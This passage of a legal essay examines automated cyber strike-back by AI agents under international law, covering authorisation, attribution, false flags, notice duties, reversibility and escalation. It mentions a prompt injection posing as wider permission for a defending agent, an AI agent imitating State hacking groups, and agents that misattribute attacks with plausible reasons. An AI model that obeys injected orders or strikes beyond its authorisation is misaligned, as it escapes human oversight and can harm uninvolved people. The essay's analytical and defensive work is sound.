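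An order to strike back should set a deadline, in minutes, after which an agent that has heard nothing must stop. It should stop without being told to, because a message may not reach it inside a hostile network if the intruder has cut its connection or if the agent is hiding its traffic. The Treaty of Ghent set similar deadlines when Britain and the United States made peace in 1814, because their captains at sea could not know the war was over. Each side had to give back any ship it captured more than twelve days after ratification off the coast of North America, or more than 120 days after in the most distant seas.

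The order should name a responsible official who can still refuse the strike, and a deputy. Naming only "the ministry" is not enough, because nobody can telephone a ministry at night and get a decision. If the official's power is delegated, the order should cite the delegation so that a reviewer can check that it covers strikes abroad and has not expired.

Two signs that an authorisation has lapsed have no counterpart in older orders. The first is that the supplier has replaced the model. The official approved a particular model and set of tools after seeing how the system behaved in tests, so the approval should lapse until someone has looked at the new model. The second is that the agent receives a change to its orders from anyone but the official, or outside the agreed channel. A prompt injection on the intruder's server, for example, may pose as a wider permission. Only the official can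 grant authority, and only through that channel, so such a change is a reason to stop. Engineers can build some of these limits into the system so that the agent cannot exceed them.

For the hospital, the government's order might name the rented server and the account the intruder is using, and allow the agent to end that account's session and block it for an hour. It would forbid any action that affects the other 300 customers and give the phone number of the official who signed it. An official could judge that order in a few minutes. An order to suspend or erase the whole server would take much longer to judge, because the official would first have to find out who the other customers are.

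## Finding out who attacked and whether the attack was unlawful

An official with the authority to order a strike can still misjudge the attack that prompted it. Seitz, the German governor in the Naulilaa affair, knew who had shot his envoys but wrongly believed that the shooting broke international law. That mistake alone made his reprisals unlawful. An automated system could make the same mistake, and it could also blame the wrong attacker.

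### From a machine to a State

Lahmann (2020), in *Hacking Back and International Law*, divides finding the culprit into three steps. An investigator identifies the computer that carries out the attack, then the person who operates it, and finally the link between that person and a State under the rules on State responsibility. His example resembles the hospital group's. On 13 March 2020 a cyberattack crippled Brno University Hospital, home to one of the largest COVID-19 testing facilities in the Czech Republic. Lahmann supposes that the authorities had found a foreign server controlling the attack and could have ended it by disabling that server. Finding the server would have completed only the first step.

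Identifying the machine, the people and the State behind an attack takes different evidence at each step. Network records can lead to a machine. To identify people, analysts compare malware, working hours and reused accounts with earlier cases, and wait for the intruder to make a mistake. The link to a State usually depends on what intelligence services know about who employs, pays or instructs those people, and little of that information passes through the victim's network. Errors also accumulate, so a system that is right 95% of the time at each step is right about all three only 86% of the time.

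Correct answers to all three questions do not settle whether the act was unlawful. If a foreign intelligence service only copied staff emails from the hospital, many lawyers would call it espionage, which international law does not forbid as such, and the hospital's government would have no unlawful act to respond to. Encrypting patient records is a stronger case for unlawfulness, but the government would still have to identify the rule it broke, and States disagree about what counts as a breach of sovereignty. Software can record when files became unreadable and how many patients were affected, and it can apply its government's published view of the law to those facts, but a court might disagree.

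### How sure a State must be

Like the Lieber Code, US Defense Department doctrine requires a careful inquiry before any reprisal. The inquiry must show that the enemy did in fact violate the law of war, and the department warns that outsiders often cannot tell whether it did. A bombardment that kills civilians may have been a reasonable mistake, or it may have been lawful because the military target was important enough. The inquiry therefore has to cover what the enemy knew and intended. Malware that shuts down a hospital in wartime may have been aimed at the hospital or may have escaped from an attack on an army's supply system, and the infected computers would look much the same in either case.

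A State that takes countermeasures judges the facts for itself and, Deeks stresses, does so "at its own risk". If it is wrong, its countermeasure is unlawful and it must answer for it. No court or treaty has definitively fixed how much proof it needs beforehand. Deeks argues that the high risk of error in cyberspace calls for a high level of confidence. In March 2020 Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said that the department cannot use countermeasures if it cannot establish, in the time it has to respond, that an act was wrongful and attributable to a State. Britain, France and the Tallinn Manual's experts hold that a State need not publish its evidence. This protects intelligence sources, but it means that outsiders may have no way to check a system's accusation, even afterwards.

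The clearest judicial test comes from a self-defence case. In 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate in the Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. At the International Court of Justice, the United States pointed out that other mines in the area carried serial numbers matching mines found aboard an Iranian ship. In 2003 the judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and put the burden of proof on the United States. Much of the evidence that links malware to a group has the same weakness, because it connects an object to a known owner without showing who used it this time.

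The law of attack is more forgiving of mistakes. A commander choosing a target in war must do everything feasible to verify that it is a military objective, and most States judge the commander on the information reasonably available at the time. But that commander normally knows which State the enemy is, whereas a strike-back system would have to find out.

A State can plead necessity without identifying the attacker, which makes the plea attractive to anyone who wants to automate strike-back, but Lahmann thinks governments should not use it that way. The plea exists for exceptional and unforeseen emergencies, and cyberattacks are now too common to count as unforeseen. A standing system that relied on the plea every week would turn the exception into the rule.

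### Whether a reasonable mistake excuses

According to Lahmann, a State that investigates carefully, strikes, and turns out to be wrong has itself breached international law, because the law does not excuse mistakes of fact. The International Law Commission's list of circumstances that excuse a breach includes consent, self-defence and necessity, but not mistake.

Some lawyers argue, mainly in connection with self-defence, that a State should be excused if it strikes the wrong target because of a reasonable mistake. Many national legal systems acquit a person who hits a stranger in the honest and reasonable belief that the stranger is attacking. Attribution in cyberspace is never quite certain, so a rule that holds States responsible for every error may leave even careful governments unable to respond. The strongest objection is that excusing the striker would leave a State that did nothing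 wrong to bear the damage. An intruder could also exploit the excuse by planting evidence against a rival, who would then suffer a strike and have no claim against anyone but the intruder.

One compromise is to excuse the mistaken strike but still make the State pay for the damage. The Commission's articles leave room for compensation in other cases where a circumstance excuses a breach. No State is known to have accepted this compromise for cyber operations, so anyone deciding whether to switch on a system should assume the strict rule applies.

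Automation would weaken the excuse of honest mistake even if the law recognised it. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA in the mistaken belief that the three were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 1995 that the soldiers had honestly believed this for good reasons, but it held the United Kingdom responsible because the authorities had planned the operation badly and given the soldiers mistaken assessments as if they were certain. An automated agent has no honest belief to excuse, so a court could examine only the planning: who tested the system, what error rate they found and why they switched it on anyway.

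### False flags, and how long the truth took

Intruders often leave evidence that points to somebody else. On 8 April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted propaganda on its social media pages in the name of a "CyberCaliphate" that claimed allegiance to Islamic State. By June French investigators were looking at APT28, a Russian group suspected of having State backing. The French government did not publicly blame Russian military intelligence until April 2025.

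On 9 February 2018, malware that analysts named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer networks at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Some of its code pointed to North Korea and some to China. About a month later, researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, showed that the strongest North Korean clue was forged. It was a hidden header that records which tools a programmer used to build a file, and it didn't match the code it was attached to. An automated tracing program that compared only headers would have found an excellent match with North Korean malware. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

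A system could trace an attack to the right machines and still blame the wrong attacker. In June 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over an Iranian group's servers and used them to plant its own malware in a Middle Eastern government's network in early 2018. That October, British and American agencies added that Turla had also acquired the Iranian group's tools. Anyone who traced the connections in 2018 would have reached servers that did belong to Iranian hackers, and a strike on Iran would have been a response to a Russian intrusion.

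States also pose as ordinary criminals. Palmer (2026), in *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage*, reported a warning from the security company NCC Group that State-backed hackers were posing as ransomware gangs and using malware that anyone can buy. This disguise changes which law applies as well as who is to blame. The hospital group's intruder, who is encrypting files one by one, looks like a criminal and may be one.

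Attribution was faster in the latest case. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers changed the defrosting settings on refrigeration equipment at about 700 French shops and other businesses, which ruined large quantities of food and started at least 15 fires. Four weeks later, the French government's cyber crisis centre published its findings in CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026). Based on converging clues, it named Iran's Revolutionary Guards as the sponsor and one of their units, Shahid Kaveh, as the perpetrator. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the clues included traces of Farsi text, as well as tools and servers that the hackers had used to scout other industrial equipment.

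An intruder could plant any one of those clues, since Farsi text is easy to type and Turla had once used Iranian servers. The French finding rests on the clues agreeing with one another and with what five government bodies, including two intelligence services, knew about the unit. The finding surprised some experienced observers. Uren (2026) wrote in *Iranian Hacks With Russian Characteristics* that the attacks "felt very Russian". Iran called the accusation "baseless and biased", according to *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (ABC News, 2026).

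The French were also careful about which attacks they covered. Uren notes that American military shops had suffered refrigeration failures in August, and that a larger wave hit supermarkets in several other European countries in early November, followed by the fridges of France's national blood service. The French report covers the October attack and some older ones, but not the November wave. The similar targets and effects would give a classifier strong grounds to attribute that wave to Iran. The evidence might eventually support that attribution, but no government had made it when France published its report.

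### Machines that name the attacker

Researchers have tried for years to automate attribution. Recent experiments show progress, but the software repeatedly misattributes malware from groups missing from its training data. Most researchers train the software on malware that human analysts have already attributed. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, started with about 3,600 samples from 12 groups. Their best conventional classifier reached a precision of 91%, meaning that roughly nine in ten of its attributions were correct. They then removed one group at a time from the training data but kept its malware in the test. Precision fell to 78% on average, because the classifier could only attribute the removed group's malware to one of the groups it knew.

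The worst result came when the Gorgon Group, which analysts suspect is based in Pakistan, was left out of training. Precision dropped to 54%, and the classifier assigned many of the group's samples to APT28 and APT29, which analysts link to Russia. A government that relied on this output would have accused the wrong country.

Williams and colleagues then built a version that can abstain. It runs a separate detector for each group and attributes a sample only if one detector is confident enough. In the hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups absent from the training data. The system abstained on 94% of those samples. On samples from groups it had trained on, it achieved 92% precision but abstained on about 30%. Abstaining is the right behaviour for a system that may trigger a strike, but a real intruder can belong to a group nobody has catalogued, and this version still misattributed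 the Gorgon samples about half the time when it had not trained on them.

Language models can use a wider range of evidence. Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, gave four models a library of 2,199 published threat reports and asked them to name the group behind 30 newer cases. The best, GPT-4o, named the right group in 63% of cases and the right country in 87%. Rani and Shukla counted an answer as right if any of three attempts was right, so these scores overstate the accuracy of a system that has only one attempt. They also took the evidence for each case from a finished report, so human investigators had already gathered it and decided what was relevant.

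The models gave plausible reasons for their wrong answers, so an official reading them would have had little reason to doubt them. In one case the system blamed APT29 for an operation by APT28, citing its usual targets and techniques, and in another it chose one North Korean group over another. Both answers named the right country, so the errors might not matter to a government that wanted to hold the State responsible. They would matter if one group were a military unit and the other a contractor, because the State is automatically responsible only for the military unit.

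Newer models are better at linking evidence to a known group but still weak at spotting deception. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested general-purpose and specialised models on tasks that security analysts do. GPT-5 linked activity to the right actor 89% of the time and to the right campaign 71% of the time. It also scored highest on detecting false flags, with 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed deceptions and false alarms lower the score. Several specialised security models scored below 0.6. In one failure, an agent blamed traffic from a bank's network on the QakBot malware because the technical traces looked similar, when the intruder was using IcedID. Models have improved since 2025, so these figures will have changed, but even a better model cannot use evidence it never receives.

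Attackers have meanwhile acquired the same tools. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 the public profiles of five State hacking groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean, and set it against AI defenders in 20 simulated intrusions. In the ten that succeeded, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agent used appeared in the official profile of the group it was imitating. Imitating a foreign intelligence service used to require specialists who had studied it, but the agent worked from a written description.

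The experiment supports a weaker claim than its subtitle, "the collapse of TTP-based attribution". TTP stands for tactics, techniques and procedures, the habits by which analysts recognise a group. Known groups share many techniques, so some overlap would arise without any imitation. The agent never used custom malware, encrypted its control channel or covered its tracks, as several of the real groups do, and an experienced analyst might notice the difference. All the runs used a single attacking model, and most of the researchers work for security companies. Whichever group it imitated, the agent began in the same way, by scanning the network and guessing passwords. This is the more troubling result for automated strike-back, because a system that responds within minutes would have only those opening moves to judge by.

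One line of work identifies the attacker's software instead of its owner. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that make an attacking AI agent reveal what software it runs on. To get a fake set of passwords, for example, the agent must write a short record explaining a change, and different language models write such records differently. The decoys identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Other tests, such as holding a connection open to see when the agent gives up, identified the program around the model from four candidates in 92% of runs. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still gave useful clues.

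The method works entirely inside the defender's network, which is an advantage over Mantis's counterstrike mode. But it identifies only the AI model the intruder used, and a teenager and an intelligence service can rent the same one. Knowing the model could still help a person find the culprit, because a company that runs it for customers may have account records that police can request.

### Why a very accurate system is mostly wrong

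Suppose that a national agency runs its classifier on all 100,000 serious intrusions it detects because it suspects one State of some of them. The State is actually behind 100, or one in 1,000. The classifier is excellent by the standards of the experiments above. It catches 99% of the State's intrusions and wrongly attributes only 1% of the others to the State.

The classifier will correctly flag 99 intrusions. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the 99,900 intrusions by other people, which is 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 flags, or about 9%, will therefore be correct. If each flag set off a strike, about ten out of eleven strikes would hit a State that had not carried out the intrusion.

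In general, the share of the classifier's accusations that are correct is *cr* / (*cr* + *w*(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the share of intrusions that come from the State, *c* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *w* is the share of other intrusions that it wrongly flags. When *r* is much smaller than *w*, most accusations are wrong, even if the classifier catches every intrusion by the State.

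| Share of intrusions that come from the State | Wrong flags among the rest | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 92% |

Wrong flags have to fall to about one in 10,000 before 90% of the accusations are right, and even then one strike in ten would hit the wrong State. The last row shows that an ordinary classifier does well if something outside it, such as a political crisis or an intelligence warning, has already narrowed the field so that one intrusion in ten comes from the State. Most of the accuracy then comes from the judgement that a crisis makes the State a likely culprit, which is one for people who follow the crisis to make. A third party would exploit that same judgement, since a State is easiest to frame when everybody already suspects it.

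Two attribution tests that are each wrong one time in 100 will both be wrong one time in 10,000 only if their errors are independent. False flags break that independence. Whoever forged the header in Olympic Destroyer wanted every test to agree, and an intruder who has taken over a rival's servers will probably use the rival's malware as well. For the same reason, an error rate measured on malware from groups that were not imitating others is a poor guide to the error rate against a group that is.

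In a test of 1,000 samples with the same proportions as the hardest experiment by Williams and colleagues, 870 would come from groups the system did not know. The system would wrongly name a group for 6% of those, or about 52. It would also name a group for about 91 of the 130 samples from known groups. More than a third of its accusations would therefore be wrong even if all 91 were right. The reported 92% precision is hard to reconcile with those proportions unless it excludes samples from unknown groups, which a system in real use can't do.

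An error rate of one in 10,000 would be hard to confirm anyway. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is that low needs about 30,000 cases by other culprits with no wrong flags, and must know the true culprit in each. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a large collection of malware labelled by group, has an estimated labelling accuracy of 96.4%. At that rate, more than 1,000 of 30,000 labels would be wrong, and the tester could not tell the classifier's mistakes from errors in the labels.

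### What a machine can establish, and how its errors come to light

Tracing a connection to a machine is the step that software does best, and software can also check the result. If a certain server appears to be controlling the encryption, the hospital's agent can block it at the hospital's own firewall and see whether the encryption stops. A mistake becomes clear within minutes and does little harm to anyone else. The check is not always reliable, because senders can forge their addresses in some kinds of flood attack, and malware may keep running without further instructions after the connection is blocked. It also does not show whether the server belongs to the intruder or to another victim whose machine is being used as a relay.

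Errors about who was behind an attack are much harder to notice than errors about which machine was used, and a strike can hide them. If the agent disables the server and the encryption stops, that is good evidence that the server was involved, but not that the agent named the right group, because the encryption would have stopped whoever was running the server. Every strike on the right machine therefore looks like a success, even when the agent blamed the wrong people, so an agency cannot learn from its operating record how accurately its system identifies attackers. It has to test the system on intrusions it staged itself, including some false flags.

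When the system blames the wrong State, the first sign may be a protest from that State, but guilty States protest too, so the government learns little from it. Iran's denial in November would have been much the same whether or not the French were right. Better evidence comes from another government's intelligence, a security firm that finds a forged header, or a prosecutor's file. In the cases above, such evidence took between a month and several years to appear. By then the strike would be long over, and the other side might have responded.

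The system should also handle findings about people differently from findings about States. An agent can gather clues, list the groups that fit them, identify what would count against each and report how often it has been wrong in tests. It should be able to answer "unknown", and its designers should expect that answer most of the time. Its output is a lead for an investigator, who needs the raw records as well as the agent's account because an agent can explain a wrong name as fluently as a right one.

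Speed and proper attribution might be compatible in one situation. A government that has already spent weeks attributing a campaign could have a system watch for the same unit's return, so that the system only has to recognise a known attacker. France could now do this with the tools and servers it has linked to Shahid Kaveh. But imitators can learn from its public report which features France associates with Shahid Kaveh, and the November fridge attacks show how soon a government may face a case that closely resembles the last one but is not known to come from the same people. A match would be a good reason to alert an official immediately, but not to strike before the official responds.

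## Warning the other side, and stopping when the attack stops

A government that has correctly identified the culprit and the breach must still give the culprit a chance to stop, because the purpose of a reprisal is to bring the other side back to the law. The injured State must first demand an end to the violation and try milder means. Because the aim is compliance, it should also choose measures it can undo, and it must stop when the other side complies. Software can send a demand in a fraction of a second, but a foreign government needs much longer to read it, check the facts and act on it.

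### The call, the notice and the urgent case

Article 52 of the International Law Commission's articles requires an injured State to call on the responsible State to stop the wrongful act and make good the damage before taking countermeasures. Lawyers call this demand a *sommation*. The Commission's commentary, reprinted in *Countermeasures*, explains that countermeasures can have serious consequences, so the other State should learn of the claim and have some opportunity to answer it. The commentary sets no minimum time between the demand and the countermeasures. A draft that the Commission circulated in July 2001 accepted that the interval might be short, but the final version omits the remark.

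A State can make the demand before the attack it responds to. According to the commentary, States have usually negotiated at length before either considers countermeasures, and a State that has already presented its claim need not do so again. A government could therefore call on another State in March to end a hacking campaign and act against the same campaign in June. Making the demand early is the most promising way to reconcile it with a fast response, although someone would still have to establish that the June intrusion belonged to the campaign.

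The injured State must also announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, which gives the other State a chance to reconsider its conduct. This notice may follow the call or go out at the same time. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by a European and a Chinese team of lawyers, adds that the injured State need not say which measure it has chosen. The report also values the notice as a protection against mistakes, because an accused State can clarify the facts before countermeasures are taken against it.

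The article makes an exception for urgent countermeasures that are necessary to preserve the injured State's rights. In the commentary's example, a State that expects countermeasures could quickly empty its accounts in the injured State's banks, so the injured State may freeze the accounts before announcing its decision. The exception covers only the announcement and the offer to negotiate. The injured State must still call on the other State to comply, and both teams in Chen and colleagues agree on this.

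Read literally, the article would let a system send a demand and strike one second later. This would defeat the purpose of the demand, which is to give the other State a chance to answer. Schmitt's view that an automatic countermeasure without notice can be lawful is therefore easier to defend when the State omits the announcement of the countermeasure than when it omits the demand.

The article also requires the injured State to suspend its countermeasures without undue delay if the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both States. It may resume them if the other State obstructs the proceedings in bad faith. A network sensor cannot detect a court filing, so an official has to know that the system is running and switch it off.

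### Warnings in war

The wartime rule is stricter. The Yugoslavia tribunal required a formal warning that had failed to end the violations, and it listed no exception for urgent cases. A belligerent reprisal therefore has to wait until the enemy has had time to comply and has not done so. The British reservation to Additional Protocol I also allows reprisals only after a warning has failed. No automatic system could lawfully carry out a reprisal for a first violation within minutes, however accurate it was.

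After one attack on a hospital, a government could formally warn the enemy that it will respond if the attacks continue. The warning has to contain a demand and go through a channel that the other side reads, as the Naulilaa arbitrators' rejection of the German radio broadcasts shows. An automatic message to the administrator of an attacking server would not meet the second requirement unless the administrator worked for the enemy government.

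The judges also allowed reprisals only after other means had proved ineffective. An AI security system cannot try the usual alternatives, which are protests, appeals through a neutral State and public exposure. It could try technical ones, such as isolating infected machines. Isolation may end the harm without making the enemy obey the law, so a government might argue that it is no substitute for a reprisal. That argument would be hard to sustain if the government had not tried diplomacy either.

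The Commission's articles do not separately require that countermeasures be a last resort, and the two teams in Chen and colleagues disagree about whether they should. The European team accepts the articles as they stand. The Chinese team thinks that a State excused from giving notice should accept a stricter duty in exchange, and should always try to settle the dispute first, even in urgent cases. It considers this reasonable because one government can always ask another to talk. An automated system could send that request, but officials would have to conduct the talks.

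### What States have said about notice

Costa Rica faced the hospital's problem on a larger scale in 2022. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) describes a wave of ransomware attacks from April to June that locked systems at the finance ministry and at the fund that runs the country's public health care. Doctors could not open patients' records, which delayed treatment. Two criminal groups based in Russia demanded $25 million. Costa Rica refused to pay, declared a national emergency and asked Microsoft and several governments for technical help.

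Dias asks whether Costa Rica would have had to contact the responsible State, if there was one, before taking countermeasures. The attacks continued for weeks, so there was time to send a demand. She concludes that the existing rules are flexible enough to allow quick and covert responses. Costa Rica seems to agree, since Chen and colleagues list its 2023 position among those that accept urgent cyber countermeasures without prior notice.

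The UK has gone furthest in relaxing the warning requirements. In 2018 its Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, rejected an absolute duty to notify a hostile State before answering a covert intrusion. He argued that international law could not require a countermeasure to "expose highly sensitive capabilities". In 2021 the UK took the same position on the call to comply, which the Commission's articles require even in urgent cases. It also said that because cyber activities may start and stop almost instantly, a wider pattern of them may together make up the wrongful act.

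Other governments keep notice as the general rule. The Czech Republic requires the injured State to call on the responsible State to meet its obligations. It excuses the injured State from giving notice in urgent cases only if that State can attribute the attack. Austria accepts that the notice requirement may not apply to urgent countermeasures, which it thinks will be particularly necessary in cyberspace. Slovenia's position is the most recent of these, published in 2026 according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. It allows urgent countermeasures without warning but advises caution where non-State groups are involved and attribution is uncertain.

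| State | Notice before a cyber countermeasure | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Not always required; the same applies to the call to comply | Secrecy of capabilities; very short attacks |
| United States, in Deeks | Depends on the circumstances of the case | Secrecy or urgency |
| France, in Deeks | The general rule, with exceptions | Urgent need to protect the State's rights |
| Netherlands, in Deeks | Required in principle | Need for immediate action |
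| Czech Republic | Required, and so is the call to comply | Urgency |
| Austria | May not apply to urgent countermeasures | Urgency |
| Slovenia | Required in principle | Urgency, given the nature of cyberspace |

None of these governments insists on notice in every urgent case, but they do not represent the world as a whole. Chen and colleagues list Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan and the African Union among those that have published views on cyber law without mentioning countermeasures. Brazil has questioned whether the Commission's rules went beyond existing custom. China strongly opposed a UN text on cyber countermeasures in 2017 and now mostly stays silent while pressing for limits. A strike without notice is therefore likely to draw a protest from a State that has never accepted the exception for urgent cases.

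Secrecy is a good reason to hide the tool and timing of a strike, but a weaker reason to leave out the demand, which need not mention either. A demand does show that the victim has discovered the intrusion, and a spy who learns this may move to another server. This matters less in a ransomware attack, because the intruder is locking files openly and expects the victim to notice.

If the wrongful act is a pattern of short attacks, as the UK suggests, the injured government has time between them to send a demand. Speed justifies skipping the demand only when the first attack is so serious that waiting for a second would be intolerable. Deeks nevertheless expects the urgency exception to become the norm in cyberspace, partly because public warnings have had little effect on Russia and China.

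### A strike that sends no message

Article 49 permits countermeasures only "in order to induce" the responsible State to comply, and a government cannot respond to pressure it does not know about. If a server goes offline at three in the morning and comes back at nine, its owner will probably suspect a fault. A foreign intelligence service that was using the server may suspect a strike, but it cannot be sure who carried it out, which of its operations provoked it, or what it would have to stop doing to avoid another.

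The Chinese team in Chen and colleagues argues that the responsible State must be able to perceive even an urgent countermeasure, and must be notified at the same time or promptly afterwards. The European team also expects notice afterwards. Deeks thinks the duty of prior notice fits cyber operations badly, but she worries that the target may mistake an unexplained strike for a new violation and respond to it. She recommends that the United States announce in advance which kinds of attack it will answer with countermeasures, and tell the target shortly after each strike what it did and why.

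Her general announcement would be clearer than the German broadcasts of 1914 because it would be addressed to other States. But it would come before any violation, so she could not use it to call on a State to stop a violation already under way. It could reduce confusion after a strike, but it would not replace the call to comply.

A silent strike that disables a server only prevents the other State from continuing its attack for a while. Its officers can rent another server within minutes, and their government has not decided to change anything. There is still a reasonable argument for silent strikes, because the call demands an end to the wrongful act and disabling the server appears to achieve that. Dias also gives disabling the computers used in a ransomware attack as an example of a possible countermeasure.

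A strike is much easier to defend as a countermeasure if a message goes with it. Without one, it is purely protective, and the government would do better to plead necessity, which concerns averting harm and does not depend on persuading anyone. Slovenia lists the health of the population among the interests that may justify such a plea. But the conditions for necessity are harder to meet, and a government that never intends to admit the strike cannot openly offer any legal defence.

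### Undoing the measure and ending it

Under article 49, a countermeasure suspends an obligation "for the time being", and the injured State should, as far as possible, choose one that lets it resume performing the obligation later. This wording covers the obligation more than the damage. A State that erases a foreign server can resume respecting the other State's sovereignty the next day, but the data will still be gone. The Commission addresses this gap in its 2001 draft commentary, where it accepts that some side effects may be irreversible but adds that irreparable damage to the responsible State could amount to punishment.

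In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a countermeasure must be reversible. It did not need to decide whether Czechoslovakia, Slovakia's predecessor, had met that condition when it diverted the river, because it had already found the diversion disproportionate. The Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree whether a State must choose the option that is easiest to reverse, or only one that it can feasibly reverse. Deeks recommends the reversible option whenever it is feasible, though she thinks that encrypting a Russian government server beyond recovery might be a proportionate response to election interference.

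Of the hospital agent's three options, only cutting the session leaves almost nothing to undo. Restarting a suspended server does not restore the hours of service its customers lost, and erasure is permanent for anyone without a backup. A system could rank its options by reversibility without knowing anything about the attacker, so this is one of the easier conditions to automate.

Deciding when to stop is harder because the rules for peace and war differ. A belligerent reprisal must end when the enemy's violation ends. In peacetime, article 53 allows a countermeasure to continue until the responsible State has stopped its violation and made reparation, so the countermeasure can lawfully outlast the attack. Deeks adds that if an intrusion is part of a series, the injured State may continue until the series ends.

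The European team in Chen and colleagues holds that a countermeasure begun under the exception for urgency must end when the urgency does. If the hospital's files are safe but the responsible State has paid nothing, the injured State may still press for compensation, but it now has time to give notice and offer talks. An automatic strike should therefore stop when the emergency is over, and officials should decide whether to begin a new measure to obtain reparation.

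### The hospital, minute by minute

Suppose a government system is defending the hospital group's network with the group's consent. After 90 seconds it has traced the encryption to the rented server. The later times in the table are assumptions, and a well-prepared country might be faster.

| Time since the encryption began | What the defenders have found | Whom they can usefully contact |
|---|---|---|
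| 90 seconds | The server's address and the rental company | The rental company and the duty officer |
| 5 minutes | Whether isolating infected machines stops the encryption | The host country's 24-hour contact point for cybercrime |
| 1 hour | Account records, if the company cooperates | The host government, with a request to act |
| Weeks or months | Perhaps a responsible State | That State's foreign ministry |

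The law requires a demand to the responsible State, which appears only in the last row. At 90 seconds nobody knows whether any State is responsible. Sending the demand to a State that is only suspected would mean accusing it on evidence that could easily be false, and sending it to every likely State would not amount to a serious demand on any of them.

The host country is easier to find than the attacker, but it has done nothing wrong unless it knowingly tolerates the attack. Once a message has made its government aware of the attack, the host has some time to act. A strike a minute after the message would come before the host had breached any obligation.

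Warning the intruder would be less useful. A warning gives a State the chance to return to compliance, but the intruder is a criminal who, on learning that the defenders have found the server, may encrypt the remaining files faster or destroy the keys. The defenders lose little by not warning the intruder while they contact the rental company, which can close the account without breaking into anything.

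An automatic notice to the company should be short enough for a night-shift technician to act on. It would give the server's address, the account or session if the system has found it, the exact time with its time zone, and a few lines of the traffic linking the server to the encryption. It would state the harm, ask the company to cut that session and preserve its records, and give a telephone number that a person answers. The copy for the host government would also name the authority making the request and ask the government to act. If the sender's government had already decided on a measure, the notice could mention this without describing the measure.

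Emergency contacts with the large hosting companies should include an agreed way to verify that a notice is genuine. Otherwise an intruder could send false notices to get a rival's server taken offline.

A mistaken notice does little harm. The company that receives it may reply that the address now belongs to a clinic, and the defenders learn of their error without harming the clinic's patients. A mistaken strike would hit the clinic before the defenders learned of the error. A system can therefore send notices automatically in circumstances where it should not strike automatically.

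If officials approve a strike, the system needs a signal for ending it. A halt in the encryption is a poor signal because it has several possible causes. The intruder may have given up, the hospital may have isolated the last infected machine, or the software may have run out of files to encrypt. The strike itself may also have interrupted the attack, and while the server is offline, nobody can observe whether the intruder would continue. The company's confirmation that it has closed the account is a better signal. If no confirmation comes, the system has to lift the strike briefly and check whether the attack resumes.

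If the six-hour suspension begins at minute 2 and the company closes the intruder's account at minute 15, the suspension keeps 300 strangers offline for 5 hours and 47 minutes after the attack has ended. Ten-minute blocks, renewed only on new evidence, would end seven minutes after the same attack. Shorter blocks give a patient intruder more chances to resume, but the hospital can use the first block to isolate its own machines, which leaves it less exposed when the block ends.

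Like the agent's own deadline, the end of a block must not depend on a command from the defender. The timer has to run on the affected server, which has to return to normal when the time runs out. If the defender had to break in again to lift the block, the strike would not be reversible in any useful sense, because the second break-in might fail.

### Two systems that answer each other

The rules on warning the other side and stopping assume that reprisals are meant to enforce the law. Francesco Romani's book *Belligerent Reprisals from Enforcement to Reciprocity* (2024), which Veronika Bílková reviews in the Lieber Institute's *Belligerent Reprisals Series*, offers a rival account. Romani observes that warring parties have also justified reprisals on grounds of punishment, deterrence and equality between the sides. In his view, reprisals restore parity and let the two sides negotiate, through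 their conduct, which rules will actually apply between them.

Automated tit-for-tat seems to fit this account better, because a system that returns whatever it receives keeps the sides level even if neither government says anything. But negotiation requires each side to recognise which act the other is answering, and a silent strike on a rented server hides this. A system deceived by a false flag would also retaliate against a State that had not attacked it.

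Bílková accepts much of Romani's description but denies that it establishes a legal rule. She argues that humanitarian law has developed over decades to protect people whatever the enemy does, and that a right to recalibrate would make their protection depend on bargaining during combat. Automation strengthens her objection because the bargaining would happen at machine speed, with no official weighing what each side was giving up. The question hardly arises in peacetime, since article 49 expressly limits countermeasures to inducing compliance.

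Unlike enforcement, which ends when the other side complies, reciprocity also has no natural end, because the two sides may never agree that they are even. Suppose two States each run a system that returns as much disruption as it has measured on its own side. Each system measures all of its own side's losses, including knock-on failures that the attacker never intended. If each measures 20% more disruption than the other side meant to cause, every reply is 1.2 times as large as the one before. After *n* replies the disruption has grown by a factor of 1.2ⁿ, so after 20 replies, which take half an hour at 90 seconds each, it is about 38 times its original size.

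Even if both systems return only 80% of what they measure, each reply is 0.96 times the last one (0.8 × 1.2), and after the same 20 replies the disruption is still at 44% of its original size. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences in measurement, since the same loss of internet access does far more harm in a highly connected country than in a less connected one. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that limiting the size of each strike would not by itself end the exchange quickly, while limiting the number of strikes would.

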